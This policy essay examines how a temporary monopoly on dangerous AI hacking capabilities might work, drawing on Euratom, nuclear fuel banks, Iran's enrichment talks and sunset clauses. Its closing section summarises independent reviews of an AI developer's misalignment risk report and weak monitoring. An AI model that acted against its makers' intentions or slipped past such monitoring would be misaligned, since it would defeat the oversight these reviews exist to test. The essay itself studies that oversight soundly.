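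Inspectors can also count nuclear material. They add what arrives at a plant to the opening stock, subtract what leaves, and compare the result with what they measure. If a plant starts with 1,000 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should have 1,050 kg, so a measurement of 1,045 kg would leave 5 kg unaccounted for. The measurements are not exact, so a patient thief might hide small thefts within the margin of error, but a large one should show up. The same check would not detect the theft of AI model weights, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. Inspectors would have to watch who had access to the file and where its contents went, and they might never learn about a copy they missed.

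A reactor typically needs fresh fuel every year or two, which gives a supplier regular chances to refuse. This recurring need is also why nuclear fuel banks keep reserves for countries whose suppliers cut them off. Model weights don't run out, so once someone outside the monopoly has a copy of a model, the monopoly holder can only withhold the next one.

Leaving an AI monopoly would also differ from leaving Euratom because model weights can be copied. When Britain left Euratom, the plutonium it kept was unavailable to France and Germany. If a country left an AI monopoly with a copy of the weights, the other members would still have theirs, and there would be one more holder. The country could promise to delete its copy, but nobody could verify the deletion by weighing what remained, as inspectors can with plutonium.

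Euratom's monopoly also stayed narrow partly because the treaty could define the materials it covered by chemical element and isotope, and uranium-235 is the same substance now as it was in 1957. By contrast, how dangerous an AI capability is depends on how well other people can defend themselves against it, and the amount of computing needed to produce it keeps falling. Euratom's record is therefore good evidence that a monopoly over a stable, measurable material can stay within its boundaries for decades, but much weaker evidence that a monopoly over AI capabilities would.

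An AI monopoly would also need faster enforcement. France told its companies to ignore the chapter in November 1965, and the Court ruled against it in December 1971. That delay was tolerable because Euratom's inspectors could still track the trade in nuclear fuel. AI capabilities spread much faster, so a member that broke the rules for that long could make the monopoly pointless before a court stopped it.

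The Supply Agency's control over contracts is easier to apply to AI than Euratom's ownership is. A sole holder that sold access to a hacking model without releasing the weights could approve or refuse each customer's contract, much as the Agency does. Such access is more like fuel than the weights are, because a customer who wants another scan has to come back for it. Computing power is also like fuel, because each hour of it can be used only once. An agency that had to sign every large contract for AI chips would control them much as Euratom controls uranium, but like any monopoly on chips, its control would reach far beyond dangerous capabilities.

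## Nuclear fuel banks and guaranteed supply

Euratom tried to secure its members' nuclear fuel by controlling every supply contract. Fuel banks leave the market alone and keep a reserve of uranium for countries whose suppliers fail them. The reserve is meant to assure countries that they can buy reactor fuel, so they have less reason to build their own enrichment plants, which could also make material for bombs.

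Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and bomb-makers want about 90 percent. The same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium to either level, and by the time the uranium reaches 4 percent, the centrifuges have done about three-quarters of the work of getting to 90. A plant that can make enough 4 percent uranium for one large reactor, roughly 20 tonnes a year, could instead make enough 90 percent uranium for about 20 bombs a year, at 25 kg each.

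A country deciding whether to build such a plant can compare the extra cost with the loss it risks by depending on others. Suppose that making fuel at home costs $100 million a year more than buying it, and that each year there is a 5 percent chance of losing the supplier, which would cost the country $3 billion. The expected loss is $150 million a year, so the country should build. A reserve that was certain to cover two-thirds of the loss would cut this to $50 million, and the country should buy. But if the country thinks the reserve has only an even chance of delivering, the expected loss is $100 million, the same as the extra cost of building, so the reserve gives it no clear reason to buy. This comparison will not decide the matter for a country that wants the option of building a bomb.

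### The bank in Kazakhstan

President Eisenhower suggested an international "bank of fissionable material" in 1953. According to Rauf (2015), a former official at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the modern version began in 2003, when the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, called for a new approach to enrichment and plutonium separation. About a dozen proposals followed. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if the IAEA could raise another $100 million. The European Union, Kuwait, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the United States had together pledged that amount by May 2009.

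The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approved the bank on 3 December 2010. Negotiating an agreement with Kazakhstan, the host, took another three and a half years, and the first uranium arrived only in October 2019. Jawerth reports in *Fully Stocked and Operational* that donors originally pledged $150 million to cover the bank's costs until 2036.

The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in 60 steel cylinders at a metallurgical plant in the east of the country. That is enough to fill the core of one typical 1,000-megawatt reactor, or to reload it three times, which would keep it running for about three years. A country with four such reactors, each reloaded once a year, would use up the reserve in nine months. Rauf notes that the market supplies more than 380 reloads a year, so the bank holds less than 1 percent of a year's trade.

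A country can buy from the bank only if it meets four conditions:

1. Something has disrupted the supply of fuel to one of its power stations.
2. It can't get the uranium on the market, from another government or in any other way.
3. It accepts IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material and is complying with the rules.
4. It has signed a supply agreement and paid the full cost of replacing what it takes.

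The IAEA's secretariat handles requests to buy fuel under rules the board set in advance, which is meant to keep politics out of individual sales. But a country is eligible only if the board has no open issue about inspections there, so board members could still make it ineligible by keeping such an issue open.

Buyers may use the uranium only in the affected power station, and may not enrich it further or resell it without the agency's consent. Further enrichment could turn the bank's 90 tonnes into enough material for more than 100 bombs. Rauf considers the conditions as a whole stricter than any country's export controls.

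The most contentious detail was whether countries that sold uranium to the bank could veto where it went next. Some suppliers wanted to keep that right. The secretariat objected that a guarantee is not credible if a supplier can block it, and insisted on buying uranium without conditions that would defeat the bank's purpose.

Nobody appears to have drawn on the IAEA's fuel bank. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that, according to the plant that stores the uranium, no one had requested any since the bank opened in 2019. There is no sign of a request after that report.

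Three governments offer guarantees of their own.

| Guarantee | Since | What it offers | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angarsk reserve | 2010 | Low-enriched uranium stored in Siberia | Russia owns it but lets the IAEA transfer it to eligible countries |
| Nuclear Fuel Assurance | 2011 | A promise not to interrupt commercial enrichment contracts | The British government |
| American Assured Fuel Supply | 2011 | A national reserve of low-enriched uranium | The US government |

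The British promise covers the risk that a government will stop a company from delivering, so it needs no stockpile. It doesn't help if the company itself can't deliver.

### Why some countries distrusted the guarantees

Many countries without nuclear weapons suspected that the guarantees would become a reason to deny them enrichment. Eight members of the IAEA's board, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, voted against the Angarsk reserve in 2009. No member voted against the agency's own fuel bank a year later, but six abstained.

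One objection is that buyers would depend on very few suppliers. Rauf lists commercial enrichment in China, France, Russia and the United States, plus Urenco, a company with plants in Europe and the United States. The bank only partly reduces this dependence. It is in Kazakhstan, which has no access to the open ocean, and the IAEA's transit agreements for it are with Russia and China. Russia has promised not to interfere with shipments across its territory, but a country that had lost its fuel in a dispute with Russia might not trust this promise. The bank also stores uranium as a chemical compound, which a manufacturer must make into fuel for a particular reactor, so a country may depend on the manufacturer as much as on the enricher.

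Iran is the usual example of a country whose nuclear fuel supply was cut off for political reasons. Under the shah, it lent about $1 billion towards a French-led enrichment plant, Eurodif, and was entitled to a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution, the new government at first abandoned much of the nuclear programme. When it later asked for its uranium, France refused. The United States also stopped supplying fuel for the research reactor it had built in Tehran, and Iran eventually turned to Argentina for fuel.

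That fuel was running low by 2009, and Iran asked the IAEA for help in buying more. The United States, France and Russia offered to arrange it if Iran first sent most of its enriched uranium abroad. The two sides couldn't agree on the timing of the exchange, and in 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent itself, which took it much closer to bomb material. An assured supply might have removed its stated reason for doing so. But Iran has also kept enriching uranium even though Russia has reliably fuelled its only nuclear power station, at Bushehr.

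The third objection concerns rights. Article IV of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and many governments think this includes enrichment. The IAEA replies that its bank is a last resort and consistent with that right. Rauf adds that the board and member states explicitly said the guarantees would not limit any country's choices about producing fuel.

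This reply is convincing on the law, but it also means that countries give up little in return for access to the bank. A country may build an enrichment plant and still buy from the bank, so the bank can only make restraint more attractive. The negotiations with Iran show what happens when a supplier asks for restraint in return.

### A shared enrichment plant for Iran

In spring 2025 the United States wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium, and Iran refused. A possible compromise was a consortium, in which several countries would jointly own an enrichment plant and share its fuel. Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025) credits the idea to Oman, which was mediating. Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* (2025) mentions a report that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had suggested it.

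Iran and the United States had different ideas of an enrichment consortium. In the Iranian version, described in RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*, Iran would enrich to low levels and send fuel to Arab partners, whose representatives would stay permanently at the site. The American envoy, Steve Witkoff, sent Iran a written proposal on 31 May. Its possible members were the United States, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and perhaps Turkey. Iran would have had to temporarily shut its underground plants and limit enrichment to 3 percent. The proposal left the location of the shared plant unclear, though The Boston Globe's *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* reported that the United States had ruled out building it in Iran.

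A senior Iranian official told Axios that a consortium inside Iran might be worth considering, but that one outside the country was "certainly doomed to fail". *Island vibes?* (Sinaiee, 2025) reports that on 4 June the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the proposal and said that halting enrichment inside Iran was "out of the question". Later that month Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

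The location mattered so much because it decided who would be safe if the deal collapsed. Iran could expel its partners and keep the centrifuges if the plant was on its soil, but if the plant was elsewhere, the partners could stop deliveries and leave Iran with nothing. Responsible Statecraft's *Let's make a deal*, written soon after the bombing, still called a consortium perhaps the only workable idea and mentioned an Iranian island as one possible site. It also acknowledged that shared plants can leak secrets. The Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan stole centrifuge designs from Urenco, a multinational company, and used them for Pakistan's bomb.

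The idea returned in February 2026. *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026) reports that Iran offered several options, including a pause of some years and an Arab-Iranian consortium based in Iran. The United States wanted Iran's three main nuclear sites dismantled under a permanent deal. The U.S. envoy, Steve Witkoff, also offered free fuel for Iran's research reactors if it gave up enrichment. He said the Iranians called this "an assault on our dignity".

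Witkoff took Iran's refusal of American fuel as proof that it only wanted to enrich. Davenport (2026) argues in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* that he should have expected the refusal. Iran sees enrichment as a matter of sovereignty and had little reason to trust an American promise. President Trump had left the 2015 nuclear deal while Iran was complying with it, and had joined Israel's attack in 2025 while talks were under way. Supplying the fuel would also have required an agreement that Congress could block, and Davenport finds no sign that Witkoff raised this.

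The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. After a ceasefire in April, the United States asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for at least 20 years, according to Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say* (2026). In June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to settle the nuclear question. In *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*, Davenport (2026) suggested that Iran could use a suspension to explore shared fuel production, and could dilute its highly enriched uranium and ship it to the fuel bank in Kazakhstan.

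The deadline passed in August without a deal. In November Iran was studying new proposals from mediators, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future*, but officials did not reveal what was in them. Nobody had set up a consortium by early December, when Araghchi said that "the path of diplomacy is not closed" (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026).

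Iran is an extreme case because the country offering to supply it has also bombed it, so its refusal is poor evidence of what Brazil or Japan would accept. It does suggest that a supply guarantee is least valuable to the countries whose restraint others most want, because they are the most likely to quarrel with the supplier. The IAEA's bank would not have solved this problem, because Iran suspended inspections at the bombed sites and so would not have qualified for the bank's fuel.

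### Guaranteed AI service in return for restraint

Under an AI version of the bargain, a country would agree not to build or keep models that can break into well-defended networks. In return, the sole holder of such models would guarantee to scan the country's software and help repair it. An access duty also gives customers a right to service, but it doesn't require them to give anything up.

Some authors propose exchanges of this kind for advanced AI in general. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested that a coalition of democracies share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support, as in Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. He hoped that even the coalition's adversaries would eventually be better off if they stopped competing and took the benefits. In the same year, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", whose members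 would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits widely and stop outsiders from undercutting them. Forethought's Intelsat for AGI would restrict its members more, since they could train the largest models only with the organisation's approval.

A country that accepted such an offer would want to know what happens if the supplier breaks its promise. Nuclear fuel banks address this with a reserve controlled by someone other than the supplier, which is hard to copy for AI. Low-enriched uranium can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, so a second store of it adds little danger. But whoever held a backup copy of a hacking model would also have the dangerous capability, which on the earlier numbers would roughly double the risk of a catastrophe.

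Uranium also keeps for many years, while a hacking model goes out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol never got into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, but its successors got in every time. A country whose reserve held only the older model would miss flaws that attackers with a newer one could find. The supplier would therefore have to deposit each new model as it appeared, and the reserve would start losing value when the deposits stopped. It might still give a country several months to find other protection, roughly what the fuel bank gives a country with several reactors.

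The bank's rules on consent are easier to copy. The American export order of June 2026 cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models regardless of what the company had promised them. A similar order could block a reserve in the same way unless the supplier's government gave up its veto in advance, as Russia did at Angarsk.

### How to tell whether an unused reserve works

The IAEA's bank may have gone unused because it reassured countries, or because it made no difference to them. The lack of withdrawals can't settle which, because the bank sells only when every other source has failed and would probably sit idle most of the time in either case. Suppose the chance of no requests by now was 95 percent if the bank was reassuring and 99 percent if it was irrelevant. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should then lower their estimate that the bank was reassuring only from 50 to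 49 percent.

Countries' decisions about enrichment are more informative. The UAE gave up enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, ten years before the bank had any uranium. It had pledged money for the bank, so it evidently thought the idea worthwhile, but the bank can't have been essential to its decision. Saudi Arabia has not given up enrichment, even though the bank is fully stocked. Its nuclear agreement with the United States, announced in July (Al-Monitor, *US announces civilian nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*, 2026), would let American companies build enrichment plants in the kingdom (Al-Monitor, *US, Saudi Arabia set to sign nuclear agreement*, 2026). This counts only slightly against the bank, because the Saudis may want enrichment for reasons unrelated to secure supply, such as keeping up with Iran.

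Government papers would be better evidence of whether the bank reassured countries. It probably did if cabinets that considered enrichment and decided against it had discussed the bank, or if their planners had lowered their estimates of the fuel stocks they needed. If the papers never mentioned the bank, it was probably irrelevant. A real emergency would provide even stronger evidence. If an eligible country lost its supplier, couldn't find another and still didn't apply to the bank, it would be hard to argue that anyone relied on it.

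The founders of an AI guarantee could collect such evidence from the start. They could offer the guarantee to some countries a year or two before others and compare how much each group spent on developing its own hacking models. If spending fell only where the guarantee applied, the guarantee would be having an effect even if no country ever used the reserve. The founders could also hold drills in which the main supplier cut off service without warning and the reserve had to take over. A successful drill would show that the reserve worked technically, but not that the supplier's government would let it operate in a real dispute.

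## Whether temporary monopolies end on time

A country that gives up its own hacking models in return for guaranteed service takes a smaller risk if the monopoly ends when its founders promised. Past monopolies and special powers came with similar promises. Some ended, and others have lasted decades past their original end date. One had no set end date but still ended.

### What happens if nobody acts

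The founders of a temporary monopoly have to decide what ends it, who can extend it and by what majority. They also have to choose between an expiry clause, which ends the monopoly if nobody acts, and a review clause, which lets it continue, as Euratom's supply rules have.

Whether a monopoly ends or continues by default can matter more than what anyone thinks of it. Suppose the two houses of a legislature and a president must all agree to pass a law, and each has an independent 70 percent chance of wanting the monopoly to continue. With an expiry clause, it continues only if all three want it to, which has a probability of 0.7³, or about 34 percent. Without one, it ends only if all three want it to end, which has a probability of 0.3³, or about 3 percent, so it continues about 97 percent of the time. Real politicians bargain and follow their parties, so the gap would be smaller in practice.

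The required majority also affects whether a monopoly ends on time. A minority can end the monopoly if each extension needs two-thirds of the votes, or keep it going if ending it needs two-thirds. Founders could also raise the threshold for renewal over time, requiring half the votes at the first renewal, 60 percent at the second and two-thirds after that. A monopoly with fading support would then lapse, but a minority could also end it while the danger was still serious.

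A mandate whose end depends on a condition also needs a default. It might end once a panel of experts agrees that the danger has passed, or it might continue only while the panel agrees that the danger remains. If the panel must be unanimous, one dissenting expert can prolong the first kind of mandate indefinitely or end the second.

### American ownership of fissile material, 1946–64

In 1946 Congress gave the new Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, ownership of all "special nuclear material" in the United States. This was plutonium and enriched uranium, essentially the same kinds of material that Euratom later owned. *Nuclear Power*, a law review article, explains that this ownership extended to material nobody had made yet, and that Congress wanted a government monopoly over civil as well as military uses.

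The law set no end date. From 1954 companies could build reactors, but they still had to lease the fuel from the government. In December 1963 a New Jersey power company announced an order for a large nuclear plant. Soon afterwards President Lyndon Johnson cut production of enriched uranium by a quarter and shut four plutonium reactors, so the government was growing less worried about military supplies just as private demand was rising. In August 1964 he signed the law that ended compulsory government ownership. His *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964) gave progress in nuclear power as the reason.

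The U.S. Congress' *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) in effect replaced the government's monopoly over the fuel companies wanted with licences. Power companies had until 1973 to take over ownership of their fuel. But the government kept the plants that could make bomb material, and remained the country's only enricher until the 1990s. The Commission also kept its existing authority to regulate the material and control exports.

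### Intelsat's interim agreements, 1964–73

The United States and its partners set up the satellite organisation Intelsat in August 1964 under interim agreements. The American company Comsat managed the system and began with 61 percent of the shares. Governments were supposed to bring permanent arrangements into force by the start of 1970, but the interim agreements would continue until they did.

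The definitive agreements came into force in February 1973, three years late. They capped any member's vote at 40 percent and phased out Comsat's role as manager. The other members had some leverage because they were paying customers whose use of satellites was growing, and because France and West Germany had started work on their own satellite in 1967.

Only the interim terms ended, though. Members still had to consult Intelsat before setting up a rival international system, and Intelsat faced little competition until the 1980s. Forethought's proposal for an Intelsat for AGI copies this sequence of interim terms followed by definitive ones.

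### Smallpox, due for destruction since 1993

The number of laboratories storing smallpox virus fell from 75 in 1975 to two by 1984, according to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*. Today's two are in Atlanta and Siberia. The World Health Organization (WHO) first planned to destroy their stocks in 1993. Grant's *WHO punts on smallpox* attributes the postponement to the United States and other developed countries, which wanted to continue research in case the disease returned.

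In 1996 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, chose June 1999 instead, but WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) explains that this date needed a further decision by the Assembly. Of the 79 countries that answered a survey, 74 favoured destruction. The Assembly nevertheless let the two laboratories keep the virus "up to, but not later than, 2002" (WHO, *Smallpox eradication*, 2000).

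In 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people in the United States. The deaths raised fears that terrorists might get smallpox, according to CBS News' *Smallpox Stocks To Survive, For Now*. The World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) dropped the fixed date for destroying the stocks and left countries to set a new one once research results allowed a consensus. Chatham House's *Smallpox* (2011) reports that African countries pressed for a new deadline in 2006. In 2011 the Assembly repeated that the stocks should be destroyed after "crucial research" but put off choosing a date for another three years, as CIDRAP News' *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* (2011) reported.

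Research on live smallpox virus has never quite finished. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) summarises the views of its expert committee from the year before. Most members saw no need for live virus in vaccine development beyond the studies already approved, but most thought antiviral drug development still required it. American regulators had just approved the first smallpox drug, and the committee wanted a second that worked differently. The regulators approved one, brincidofovir, in 2021, but in 2024 the committee recommended developing more drugs.

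These delays may have been sensible. The committee had evidence that the virus behind mpox, a related disease, could become resistant to the first drug, and WHO's member states agreed in 2024 that the smallpox research had helped during mpox emergencies. Destroying the samples would also achieve less now that scientists could make the virus from its published sequence. But the condition is so loose that the two laboratories can always propose another useful study, and consensus gives both host countries a veto. The Atlanta laboratory still held the virus when WHO inspectors visited in spring 2026, 33 years after the first date set for destroying it.

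### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25 years

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons. Those five are a closed group rather than a monopoly, but after 25 years the treaty's members had to decide how long the treaty would continue, without the option of ending it immediately. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) quotes the rule, under which a majority would extend the treaty either indefinitely or "for an additional fixed period or periods".

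Many countries without nuclear weapons worried about extending the treaty permanently. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, they saw regular reviews and periodic extension decisions as their only leverage over the nuclear powers. Malaysia and others proposed renewable 25-year periods, which would have kept the treaty in force but made the nuclear powers revisit its extension in 2020.

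Rauf and Johnson (1995) count about 80 countries that supported indefinite extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the opening debate and 10 that opposed it. A Canadian proposal for indefinite extension eventually had 111 sponsors among the treaty's fewer than 180 members. The conference adopted the extension in May 1995 without a vote, although Malaysia's delegate said a secret ballot would have turned out differently.

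In return, the nuclear powers accepted a package of promises that included stronger reviews every five years, a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, and negotiations on a treaty about fissile material (Kimball and Rydell, *The NPT in 1995*, 2020). Diplomats finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force. Twenty-six years after the 1995 conference, Du Preez wrote in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* that NPT members were at least as divided as they had been then.

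Most members wanted the treaty to last, so its extension was not a failure of the clause. But countries that give up periodic renewal in exchange for promises can no longer threaten to withhold renewal if those promises are broken. The members of an AI monopoly might face a similar offer, such as cheaper services in return for making the holder's powers permanent.

### Section 702, expired but still operating

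Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. It is a dangerous power with an expiry clause, though not a monopoly on a technology. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal lasted only two years, the shortest so far, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

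In April 2026 Congress extended the power by ten days and then by about six weeks, the second time by 261 votes to 111 in the House. Some Republicans were frustrated that the Senate would not take up a three-year renewal (The Washington Times, 2026). The power expired on 12 June, although its supporters still thought it was necessary. *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (Washington Examiner, 2026) calls this the first lapse since 2008 and blames President Trump's appointment of a housing official, Bill Pulte, to a senior intelligence post. *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also describes a months-long dispute over privacy.

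Collection continued after the power lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court authorisations stay in force until they expire. The surveillance court had reportedly approved a one-year authorisation in March, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse. Something similar nearly happened in 2024, when the court reportedly issued a one-year authorisation two weeks before the power was due to expire. After March 2027, the agencies would generally need an individual order for each target, and they had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

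In November, intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the surveillance power in Section 702. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that supporters hoped to put it in the annual defence bill before control passed to a new Democratic majority that would probably reform it. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, quotes Senator Ron Wyden, who wants major reforms first. One long-standing demand is a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages. By 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include Section 702.

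The expiry clause has been useful even though Congress usually renewed the power. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* finds that Congress has generally used renewals to change the law. In 2024, for instance, it required the FBI by law to follow its approval procedures for searching Americans' data. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, although the FBI had adopted those procedures before Congress required them.

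### Research on temporary laws

Legal scholars tend to defend expiry clauses for reasons that don't depend on powers ending. Jacob Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that legislators should lean towards temporary laws when they respond to a newly recognised risk, because they know little at first and will know more when the law comes up for renewal. Gersen also discusses the danger that politicians will use each renewal to extract favours from interested companies. Antonios Kouroutakis traces expiry clauses through British and American history in *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses* (2017) and sees them as a way for legislatures to keep control of powers they lend to governments.

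Counts of how often temporary laws lapse cover particular groups of laws, not monopolies. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, were due to expire at the end of 2005, but none did. Congress made 14 permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in March 2020. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 was originally meant to last six months, but Parliament renewed or replaced it until a permanent law took over in 2001. Texas abolishes state agencies on a set date unless legislators renew them. Since 1977 it has closed or merged roughly 90, a minority of those it has reviewed.

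Some controversial laws do end on time. The Sedition Act of 1798, which the ruling Federalists used to prosecute their critics, expired the day before their opponent Thomas Jefferson became president. The American ban on assault weapons, which manufacturers and many gun owners wanted to end, expired on schedule in 2004 after ten years. But security powers normally seem to be renewed.

### Who wanted the arrangement to end

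| Arrangement | Rule for ending it | Result | Who wanted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| American ownership of fissile material | None | Ended after 18 years | Power companies and the government |
| Intelsat's interim agreements | Target of 1970, but no automatic end | Definitive agreements in 1973 | Paying partners |
| Smallpox stocks | Fixed dates, then a condition | Both laboratories still have the virus | Many countries without it |
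| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Decision after 25 years | Indefinite extension | A minority of members |
| Section 702 | Automatic expiry | Lapsed in 2026, with collection until 2027 | Privacy advocates in both parties |

Having an end date did not determine whether a monopoly ended. The two arrangements that gave way most completely had no automatic end, but people with money wanted a change and had a workable replacement. Power companies could hold fuel under licence, and Intelsat's partners could plausibly build satellites. In both cases, the old holder also kept much of what it valued. By contrast, a country that wants the smallpox stocks destroyed has little to offer the two countries that hold them. Five hand-picked cases can't prove a general rule, but they fit the ratchet Higgs describes, in which the people who gain from a power defend it after the emergency.

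This suggests that commercial demand may decide which AI monopolies end first. Software companies would press hard to get back models that find software flaws. Few companies would campaign for the right to design pathogens, and intelligence agencies would probably want to keep a monopoly on codebreaking. A monopoly might therefore end while release is still dangerous if someone can profit from it, or last for decades after the danger has passed if nobody can.

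Two features of a limited monopoly would weaken the pressure to end it. An access duty keeps customers fairly satisfied, so they have less reason to campaign against the monopoly. The monopoly also forbids rivals to build the capability, so nobody has a replacement ready when it expires. Founders could deal with the second problem by letting licensed companies start preparing under inspection some months before the monopoly expires, much as power companies had time to take over their fuel.

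### Choosing a date when capabilities change within months

AI hacking ability advanced so quickly during 2026 that nobody setting a five-year term in April could have known which capabilities would still need guarding in 2031. If open-weight models catch up after eight months, the monopoly will restrict honest users for most of its term without keeping the capability from criminals. Five years could also be too short, since defenders might need seven.

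The best single end date depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Let E be the harm from releasing a capability one month too early and L the harm from keeping the monopoly one month too long. Expected harm is lowest when the chance that the danger has passed by the end date is E/(E + L). If early release is nine times as harmful as delay, that chance should be 90 percent. Suppose experts think the danger has a 50 percent chance of passing within 12 months and a 90 percent chance of passing within 48. The founders should then choose 48 months, and half the time the monopoly will last at least three years longer than necessary.

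Short renewable terms avoid much of this waste. With six-month terms, legislators could end the monopoly soon after the danger passed. But any renewal can fail for unrelated reasons, as the dispute over an appointment showed in June. If each renewal has a 3 percent chance of failing this way, the chance of an accidental lapse over the seven renewals needed to reach 48 months is 19 percent (1 − 0.97⁷). Busy legislators may also start to renew the monopoly without reading the evidence.

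A compromise would be one-year terms within an absolute limit of, say, four years. An independent panel could end the monopoly early if tests showed that defenders had caught up or the capability had spread anyway, but only the legislature could extend it. After four years, the founders would need to pass a new law. They could do so, since no legislature can reliably bind a later one, but they would have to argue openly for a second monopoly.

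The clause must also cover the months after expiry. A nine-month transition like Section 702's could let an AI monopoly holder train and use a new generation of models after its mandate had ended. A narrower rule would let it finish repairs already promised to customers but forbid new training runs and contracts.

Finally, the founders have to specify what happens to the weights when the monopoly ends. If the holder keeps them and others may now build the same capability, the monopoly has legally ended, but the holder may still be years ahead. If the holder must license the weights to qualified companies, rivals catch up faster, but thieves have more places to steal from. Deleting the weights avoids both problems, but it takes the tool away from defenders and requires the holder to destroy its most valuable asset. The two smallpox laboratories have been asked to do roughly the same with their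 virus stocks since 1993.

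## Outside review and the right to leave

An end date does little to help people harmed by a monopoly while it lasts. They need outsiders who can discover the harm, and a way to leave if the sole holder won't fix it.

A reviewer needs five things to restrain a sole holder:

- *access* to the models, records and staff as well as to the holder's own reports
- *expertise*, including a knowledge of how tests of AI models go wrong
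- *independence* from the holder's money and goodwill
- *a right to publish* conclusions the holder dislikes
- *power to stop* something, such as a training run or a contract

The table applies this list to two reviews of AI companies, an overseer from the early nuclear age, and a proposed board for a government AI project.

| Reviewer | Access | Expertise | Independence | Right to publish | Power to stop |
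|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | One internal report | Strong | Disputed | Subject to a veto | None |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, 2026 | Deep, for three weeks | Strong | Disputed | Subject to redactions | None |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946–77 | Guaranteed by law | Considerable | Weak | Limited by secrecy | Strong |
| Proposed project board | The same as contractors on site | Strong, if enough experts exist | Depends on appointments | Mainly through auditors' reports | Strong, but only on safety |

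### METR's reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI

On 20 October METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published a review of part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from *misalignment*, in which a model acts against its makers' intentions. It reasoned that its models probably couldn't do much harm unnoticed, probably had no severe hidden misalignment, and worked under safeguards that would probably limit any damage.

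In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less trust in the safeguards and the training, so their agreement becomes less reassuring as the models improve. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

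Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report, and those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal report, not the systems it described. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, they adjusted some wording and improved part of their method but changed no conclusions.

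The terms soon improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and desks, though Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

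Anthropic supplied extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again judged the catastrophic risk low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether any conclusion depended heavily on the missing material, so readers can at least judge how much they have to take on trust.

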